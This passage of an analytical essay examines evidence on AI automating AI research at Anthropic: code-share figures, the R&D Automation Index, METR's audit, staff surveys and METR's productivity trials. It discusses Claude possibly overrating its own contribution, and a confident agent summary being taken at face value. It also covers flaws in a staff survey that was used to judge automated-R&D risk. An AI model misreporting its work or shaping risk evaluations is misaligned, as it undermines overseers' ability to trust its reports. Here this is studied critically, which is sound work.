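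We can test the two measures against each other. If a typical engineer merged one unit of code per day in 2024, almost all of it written by people, a typical engineer now merges 8. If Claude writes 80% of that, people write the other 1.6 units. On these figures, engineers write 60% more code by hand than they did in 2024, while also directing agents that produce 6.4 units.

This is hard to believe, because one Anthropic employee quoted in the essay had written no code for about five months, and Anthropic attributes the increase to engineers now directing and reviewing rather than typing. If models write 90% of the code instead, engineers write 0.8 units by hand, 20% less than in 2024. At 87.5%, they would write exactly as much by hand as they did then.

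Both results are only rough estimates of how much code engineers write by hand. The 1.6 is too high, because the 80% is a minimum and the code it leaves to people includes automatically generated files. The 90% covers scripts and experiments that the eightfold figure may not include. Multiplying a typical engineer's output by a company-wide share also introduces some error, because the heaviest users of agents may merge far more code than their colleagues. Together, the output and share figures are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's engineers write more or less code by hand than they did in 2024, a question any of those engineers could answer immediately.

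Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because they show quantity rather than quality, and says that the eightfold growth is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It still sees the growth as a sign of acceleration, and says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. That makes deliberate padding less likely, but models can write long-winded code without that incentive. In a March poll, Anthropic staff estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI.

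Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the task for that long, so the benefit to the company is the value of having fewer errors, which could be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

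### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which tries to count research tasks instead of lines of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives Anthropic's definitions of the upper levels and its results for August. The description of AL5 below comes from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

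| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or gives limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks of work under close human direction | At least 64%, by subtraction |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

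The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. "Leads" has a narrower meaning in the index than in ordinary speech. A person who leads a research project usually decides what it is about, but at AL4 a human still supplies the prompt and supervises. The researcher in the invented example who wanted more frequent arithmetic tests could have been supervising AL4 work, even though all the research judgment was hers.

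To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. This description comes from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

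When Claude rates its own contribution, it might overestimate it, or take an agent's confident summary of its work at face value. It might also underestimate it, since a long record of human comments could make supervision look like close direction. Using a second Claude model is only a limited check, because the two may make the same mistakes. A better check would be to have people who did the tasks rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Some errors would remain, because people can misremember who did what.

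The sources matter at least as much, because work that leaves a written record is easier to sample than an hour of thought that ends with a decision not to run an experiment. An index built from written records may therefore miss some of the judgment that people contribute to research. A task list from July 2026 also includes work that became worth doing only because agents reduced the effort it took, like the 800 fixes, and agents are likely to do most of that work.

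The weight given to each category could change the result too. Suppose nine of ten task categories take equal numbers of hours, and the tenth takes as long as those nine combined. If Claude leads three of the short ones, it leads 30% of the categories but only about 17% of the hours. Neither figure measures how important the tasks were. Epoch AI faced a related difficulty in compiling its own list of AI research tasks, which it models on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. It calls the list a first attempt and has asked readers to point out tasks it missed or misdescribed.

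Some people already use the index to forecast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend a good deal on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around December 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 90% around February 2027, ten months earlier.

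Both curves also describe tasks at AL4. If Claude led 100% of tasks, people would still be writing the prompts and supervising, so forecasting full research automation requires a further assumption. The share of tasks that AI "leads" could also jump without a comparable jump in ability. Most of Anthropic's work was already at AL3 in August. If many of those tasks are just below the threshold for AL4, a modest improvement in reliability could move them all to AL4 within a few months, and the next threshold might be much harder to reach.

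### What METR could check

The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and had access to counts of lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) across the company and for some research teams. In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

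The public version relies mainly on benchmark scores, so it bears only indirectly on the code figures. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

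The company's engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, while its models improve about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of that acceleration, which would mean AI is making the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. The periods don't match exactly, and progress in models isn't expected to rise in proportion to lines of code. But using the eightfold figure as a rough measure of how much AI research has sped up would give an estimate far above METR's.

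Outside reviewers have also found mistakes in how Anthropic presents its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR later compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic always exaggerated its progress, we would expect the opposite. A laboratory may have reason to make its progress look fast to investors and slow in a document about risk, so the direction of any bias in a figure may depend on the kind of document it appears in.

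Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own employees, which may allow better checks. The evaluators could compare a sample of code with the records of who wrote it, or measure how long staff spend on review. Publishing even a rough average of review time would help outsiders judge the speed gain more than another increase in the share of code would.

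### What insiders learn that the records leave out

An outsider who believes the 80% figure already knows much of what an Anthropic engineer learns by watching an agent write her code. The figure also covers colleagues whose work the engineer never sees. The rise from a few percent to 80% was strong evidence against the view that agents would stay useful only for small, isolated pieces of code. A further rise to 95% would be much weaker evidence about full research automation, because we should expect it whether or not models acquire good research judgment.

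Using the agents teaches the engineer things that the share doesn't measure. She knows roughly how often she has to start again, which tasks she has stopped delegating, and whether reviewing the code is tedious or difficult. She may also be using newer models than the published figures cover. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, after the month that the 80% figure describes. Because the share of work that Claude leads can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, a publication delay of a few months puts outsiders at a substantial disadvantage.

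Insiders expect automation earlier than outsiders do. If a difference remains even when outsiders know and believe the same published shares, agents writing most of the code cannot explain it. It would have to come from selection, access to newer models or the details of daily use.

Neither the engineer nor the outsider can observe what the engineer would have produced in the same months without the agent. She would have written less code, but she might have chosen fewer and better experiments, or asked a colleague who knew the answer. Even people with access to all of Anthropic's records have this problem. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in response to METR's assessment that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

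Records of merged code also give almost no information about research judgment. Two teams could merge the same number of lines, with Claude writing 80% for each, while one team tests promising ideas and the other wastes its computing budget. Their code records might look identical for months, until the experiments produce results.

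## Surveys: how much each group uses agents, and the gains they report

Code records cannot show what engineers would have produced without agents, but engineers can estimate this in a survey. Surveys can also cover academics, whose code companies do not track. If experience with agents explains why laboratory staff forecast earlier dates than academics, laboratory staff should have considerably more of it. The surveys below neither confirm nor refute that they do.

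### How much laboratory staff and academics use agents

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and 55% used it every day for debugging. Lab staff probably use agents much more heavily now, since most of OpenAI's researchers run several at once at some point each day. For comparison, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow finding that 47% of developers use AI tools daily.

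There is much less data on academics. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, but METR's written results don't give a separate figure for academics, and theirs can't be worked out from the total. Overall use would be 50% if none of the academics and about 79% of the other respondents regularly used it, or if all of the academics and about 21% of the others did.

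A separate figure would still be hard to generalise from. METR found academics through institutional and conference directories, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. If a quarter of academics used agents heavily and were three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about AI tools, they would make up half of the academics who replied. METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each, which may have brought in some people with little interest in agents.

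The best documented of several reasons to expect a difference is access to unreleased models. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff were already estimating how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview. In mid-April, only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies had been given access to that model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). An academic who used agents all day, with an unlimited budget, would still have been using a weaker model, so hours of use alone would understate the difference in experience.

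Cost and data rules may also reduce academics' use of agents. Laboratory staff presumably don't pay for models that their employer makes, while a university group has to pay for them from a grant. Some academics also work with medical or personal records that they aren't allowed to send to an outside company. It is unclear how much either reason reduces use, but METR asked respondents what they spend on AI tools, so its data could help test the effect of cost.

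Academics may, however, get more from an agent per task than laboratory engineers do, because of the kind of code they write. Anthropic's staff often did tasks themselves when the work depended on knowledge of their team's code, because explaining it to Claude took longer than doing the work. One of them said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". A PhD student who writes a new script for each experiment has plenty of throwaway code and little old, shared code.

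### What Anthropic's staff reported

In the August survey, staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average, compared with 20% a year earlier. For 14% of them the gain was over 100%. If "59% of their work" means 59% of their hours, and all the gain came from those hours, the assisted work was about 1.85 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. (The unassisted 41% of the time yields 0.41 units of output, so the other 59% has to yield 1.09.)

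Staff still supervised most of this work closely. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean they would not check the work at all, and others may have meant it needed a light check. The survey dates from the time of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, several generations ago, so the figure is a poor guide to current practice.

Anthropic also interviewed 53 of the respondents. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or unimportant, and kept high-level thinking and design decisions for themselves. This fits the survey, in which design and planning had the smallest productivity gains. So even staff who spent most of the day with Claude mainly saw it do engineering work. Many interviewees said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was changing, and the share of Claude Code sessions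 that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10% between February and August 2025. But planning code is still quite different from deciding which experiment to run.

Most staff spent a little less time on each kind of task and produced considerably more, but some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. They attributed this to debugging, cleaning up Claude's code, and having to understand code they had not written.

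The way Anthropic recruited respondents may have raised the averages. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in Slack channels, where people with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to respond. The other 64 came from messages to 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, also begins by asking for the respondent's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its main product was. For the comparison with 2024, they had to remember how much of their work had involved AI a year earlier and choose a range 20 percentage points wide.

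In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that answers varied widely around a geometric mean of about four. It also estimates that a gain of this size would speed up overall AI progress by less than a factor of two.

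The reported gain rose from a factor of 1.5 (the 50% gain from August) to a factor of 4 in seven months. Some of that rise is probably real, because the models improved a great deal. But Anthropic changed the question and polled only research teams the second time. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases and subtleties.

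### Speed gain and value gain

The size of the reported gain depends on which tasks are counted, because people who use agents do their old tasks faster and also take on tasks that would not have been worth the effort before. Anthropic's staff estimated in August that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of such new tasks. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so these tasks made up about 16% of the total.

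METR therefore separates speed gain from value gain, which is how many times more valuable a person's output is with AI than without it. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to her project. If she counts it, her estimate of her speed gain goes up a lot, even though the dashboard adds little to the value of her work.

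METR gives numbers for a similar case. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI does not help with her other work that week.

- Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours.
- Her speed gain is 156 / 40 = 3.9.
- Suppose the website is worth twice as much to her as 4 hours of her ordinary work. The week is then worth 36 + 8 = 44 ordinary hours.
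- Her value gain is 44 / 40 = 1.1.

She could truthfully report that her week's work would have taken almost four weeks without AI, although AI had made her only 10% more useful.

The difference can also go the other way. An Anthropic engineer who normally worked on back-end systems built a complex user interface with Claude and said he could not have done it himself. It makes little sense to ask how long it would have taken him without AI, but the interface may have been very valuable.

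METR considers value gain much closer to what matters for research automation, which is how much more an employee contributes to AI progress. It guesses that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys count the extra tasks and so overestimate their gain. Anthropic's March estimate was meant to exclude those tasks, since it covers only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. To answer properly, a person has to imagine in some detail what they would otherwise have worked on that month, and someone replying to a quick poll may not do that.

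### What METR's respondents reported

METR asked respondents about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Typical answer |
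|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | Productivity with Claude | 1.5 times (average) |
| Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Output compared with having no AI | About 4 times (median) |
| METR's respondents, early 2026 | Speed gain | 3 times (median) |
| The same | Value gain, asked in three ways | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |
| The same, looking back to March 2025 | Value gain | 1.3 times (median) |
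| The same, looking ahead to March 2027 | Value gain | 2.5 times (median) |

Answers to the three value questions agreed less than METR expected. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value without it, but answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected speed gains to exceed value gains by more than they did. Still, individual answers were moderately consistent, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for contradictions and other signs of carelessness.

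Consistent answers can all be wrong in the same direction, so METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold value gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR found somewhat implausible. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. None of the seven claims clearly held up, but we should expect the most exaggeration in extreme answers, and these have little influence on a median.

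The median recalled for March 2025, 1.3, gives reason to doubt the other figures. METR notes that it matches what programmers in its 2025 trial believed about their own speed at around that date, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The match suggests that the survey respondents and the programmers formed much the same impression.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence of how valuable the tools are. It had Claude guess each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Most of the benefit of an employee's extra output also goes to the employer, so the employee has no reason to pay the full value of that output.

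### Who reports the largest gains

Respondents reported larger value gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups. We would expect this pattern if heavy use makes people more productive, but also if people who already find agents useful choose to use them more, or if enthusiasts both use agents heavily and overestimate their gains. Each person answered the survey only once, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

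METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group METR studied. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may have corrected too far. They may also do work that agents help with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where agents help a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

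If METR is right that knowing about one sobering experiment lowered its staff's reports of how much they gain from agents, such reports depend partly on what people have read and heard. Working beside enthusiastic colleagues could likewise raise the gains that laboratory employees report, so their estimates may already include some of their colleagues' optimism.

Reported speed gains inside and outside Anthropic are closer than the gap in forecasts might suggest. In early 2026, METR's respondents reported a median speedup of 3x, and Anthropic's research staff reported about 4x with a stronger model that few other people could use. The questions differed, and METR's respondents were mostly people who chose to answer a survey about AI, so academics in general may well be further behind. But these surveys don't suggest that laboratory staff get far larger gains than other committed users. If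 experience explains much of the gap in forecasts, the explanation must be either something the questions didn't cover, such as seeing how fast successive internal models improve, or the inexperience of academics who rarely use agents.

METR's respondents also forecast their own gains, and they expected growth to slow. Their median value gain rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. If it grew at the rate Kokotajlo assumes for the speed gain in his forecast of an automated coder, it would reach about 6.3 by then. The comparison is loose, because value probably grows more slowly than speed, and someone can expect modest help in their own job while believing that a laboratory will soon automate research. Still, if daily use of agents were enough to make people expect very rapid progress, the median forecast would probably be higher than 2.5.

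### A survey used to judge risk

Anthropic has also used a staff survey in a safety decision. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous research had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

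METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects mainly to the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought replacement had a 45% chance would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it had almost none. Even if all 16 employees chose that answer, Anthropic could not conclude that the risk was very low.

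METR also thought the survey might nudge people towards that answer. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to deciding whether a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules applied, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had given the convenient answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

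The other criticisms were that 16 people is a small sample and that employees who have used a model only briefly are probably poor judges of what someone could get it to do. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months with no reports that it had automated an important field of research.

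Anthropic was expected to revise the report to correct its account of the one employee who had never directly answered the main question. That correction would not address METR's other criticisms of the survey, which METR kept in its updated review. When Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with these people, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

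The bias here probably runs in the opposite direction from the bias in the productivity polls, because employees had reasons to overstate how much Claude helps them but to understate how close it was to a dangerous threshold. Interpreting laboratory staff's experience as evidence therefore depends on knowing what they were asked.

### Better questions

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, use larger samples, word questions neutrally, and let people give any probability, or at least offer an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommends surveying managers and researchers who study productivity. Managers can see what a whole team delivers and whether the work was needed. But they may have approved the spending on agents, which would give them a reason to judge it worthwhile.

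Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the survey regularly and asking about each kind of task separately, from writing code to designing experiments and reviewing AI output. They would ask how many hours a week AI saves on each task and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The answers could show whether gains were spreading from engineering work to research judgment, which an overall figure of four cannot show.

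They also point out a weakness that will get worse as automation advances. Once agents do a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. For instance, if agents did all the monitoring of training runs, a researcher might forget to count monitoring when estimating how much AI helps her. People also get used to good tools and expect more from an improvement before they consider it meaningful. Reported gains could therefore level off while automation continued.

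To supplement these reports, Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time, including time spent instructing agents and checking the agents' work. Published figures for the share of code written by AI don't count this time. The software would raise privacy concerns, and it would miss work done away from the computer, such as thinking about a problem on a walk.

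### Use and forecasts in the same people

None of these surveys reports both how much each person uses agents and when that person expects research automation. The evidence linking use to forecasts therefore comes from comparisons between groups and individuals' accounts of what changed their minds. METR's survey comes fairly close, because it recorded how much people used AI and the value gain they expected in a year. METR reports that heavier users claim larger gains, but not whether they also expect those gains to grow faster.

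Surveys of ordinary users are less relevant but much larger. Anthropic (2026) launched one in April to study, among other things, whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 9,700 Claude users answered an Anthropic survey on how many of their tasks AI could do. The "half" of users in the headline seems to include the 33% who chose "30 to 60 percent", many of whom may have meant less than half. Only about 18% chose a higher band. Far more expected AI to reach those higher bands within 12 months. But all of them already use Claude, and without a comparison group we cannot tell whether using it made them expect such rapid improvement.

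Two existing proposals could be combined to answer the question. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff how much they expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. METR would like to repeat its questions about what people would accept in return for losing their AI tools, this time taking the tools away from some randomly chosen participants for a month. If researchers gave forecasts before and after that month, any average difference between the forecasts of those who lost their agents and those who kept them would be an effect of using agents. The effect might be small even if experience matters a great deal, because participants would still remember the previous year. Giving agents to academics who have never used them would be a better test, if enough of them can still be found.

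## Experiments: reported speed against measured speed

Surveys record how much faster people believe agents make them. An experiment can check that belief by randomly assigning which tasks they do with AI. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025, partly to learn how close AI was to automating a lab research engineer's work. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) quotes an email in which METR said that people often proposed answering this question by simply asking lab employees how much AI speeds them up.

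### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

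Each programmer listed tasks, split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

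The programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests instead of timing fixed tasks.

| Who estimated, and when | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
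| The programmers, before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 54 machine-learning experts included academics and staff at frontier laboratories, and none predicted a slowdown. Becker and colleagues report the two groups together, so we can't tell whether the laboratory staff's forecasts were less accurate than the academics'.

The 19% is adjusted for task difficulty. Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F*, where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1.

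With AI, the programmers worked at 1 / 1.19, or 0.84, times their speed without it, but they believed they had worked at 1 / 0.80, or 1.25, times that speed. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed them only slightly. Even then, their belief that it had saved them 20% of their time would have been far from correct. The evidence that they misjudged their speed is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

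### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence about nine and evidence against six. These findings are tentative because 16 programmers are too few for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

Three of the likely causes concern the programmers and their projects. The programmers knew the code so well that they had little to gain from help, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of tasks they had done often. The projects were large and complex. Much of what a person had to know to change them safely was also not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work.

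The AI tools were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and 56% of the programmers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all of that work and did the task by hand.

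The programmers didn't have to use AI, though, so they could have avoided the slowdown by not using it when it didn't help. The fifth likely cause is that they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

The evidence counts against some obvious objections. Most of the models were at or near the frontier at the time, programmers rarely used AI on tasks where it wasn't allowed, and the slowdown remained among those who used similar editors whether or not AI was allowed. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, but the one programmer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that a programmer could also be faster with AI because their unaided skills had weakened.

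The 19% slowdown applies to experts working on old, familiar code with models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how present agents affect anyone's speed. Why the programmers believed they had worked faster is a more lasting question.

### Why users misjudge their own speed

A programmer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI can't know how long it would have taken without it. She can't repeat the task to find out, because she now knows the solution. METR couldn't observe this counterfactual time for any single task either, but it could compare average times across many tasks randomly divided into two groups.

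Each programmer worked both with and without AI, but a 19% slowdown is too small for one person to notice reliably from their own tasks. Each completed only about 15 tasks. Forecasts of how long the tasks would take without AI averaged about 110 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 70. If one programmer's tasks varied that much, the difference between the average of eight tasks and the average of seven would have a standard error of 70 × √(1/8 + 1/7), or about 36 minutes. A 19% slowdown on a 110-minute task is only about 21 minutes.

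The programmers tracked their time fairly accurately. METR's main measure was their own record of how long each task took, and on a subset of tasks where METR compared these records with screen recordings, the two gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. The programmers therefore wrote down times that showed a slowdown but still concluded that AI had made them faster.

They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, and the slowdown was worse on tasks where they predicted smaller savings. Experience can therefore be a fair guide to which tasks to delegate even when it is a poor guide to whether delegation saves time overall.

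People may also mistake ease for speed. Some of the programmers found working with AI less effortful, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey in which engineers' satisfaction with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, correlated at only 0.34 with the time they thought it saved them. Nearly 400 of them were very satisfied although they reported saving just 30 minutes a week. A tool may be worth having because it makes work more pleasant, but someone asked about speed could easily count that benefit as time saved. This explanation is still a guess, and Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the work does not fully address why the gap in perception exists.

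People don't always overestimate the benefit. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had programmers write a basic web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. They had estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). But their estimate may have been right, since the confidence interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%. In another trial with a set task, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that AI made a company's programmers about 21% faster.

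*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a systematic review, found that positive effects appear more strongly in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. But METR's trial appears to be the only one that has compared perceived and measured speed for experienced programmers on their own real work. It had only 16 participants, and the Copilot trial points weakly in the opposite direction.

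### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it published estimates based on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
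| Returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| New programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely not to take part, so the estimated gain is probably too low.

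Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the tasks left in the experiment take 14 hours without AI and 12 with it, so the measured saving is only 14%.

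This argument assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The 2025 trial gives this some support, since participants were roughly right about where AI would help more and wrong only about the overall effect.

METR also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to turn down an experiment that banned AI half the time. This probably biases the estimate downwards too, if the people who left were those who would lose the most by working without AI. But lower pay may also have driven away busy people regardless of what they thought of AI, and the effect of losing them is unclear.

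Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, unaided work would look faster than it was, and AI would look less useful. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. This could bias the result either way, depending on which condition produced more thorough work.

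Running several agents at once made it hard to record how long each task took. A programmer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else until it finishes may count the whole wait, which makes AI look slow, or she may leave out the minutes she spends checking on the agent and remembering where she was, which makes AI look fast. METR does not say which is more common.

METR believes that AI probably sped up these programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants and considers its measurements only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR is therefore relying partly on the kind of testimony that its first trial gave reason to distrust. Participants' refusals to work without AI are somewhat better evidence, because they gave up paid work by refusing. But most participants in 2025 kept using a tool that had slowed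 them down, so reluctance to give up AI does not prove that it saves time.

To reduce these problems, METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to set tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then withhold particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would volunteer if they might have to work entirely without AI.

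### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time saving for individuals ranged from a factor of about 2 to 12, or from 1.5 to 13 allowing for statistical uncertainty.

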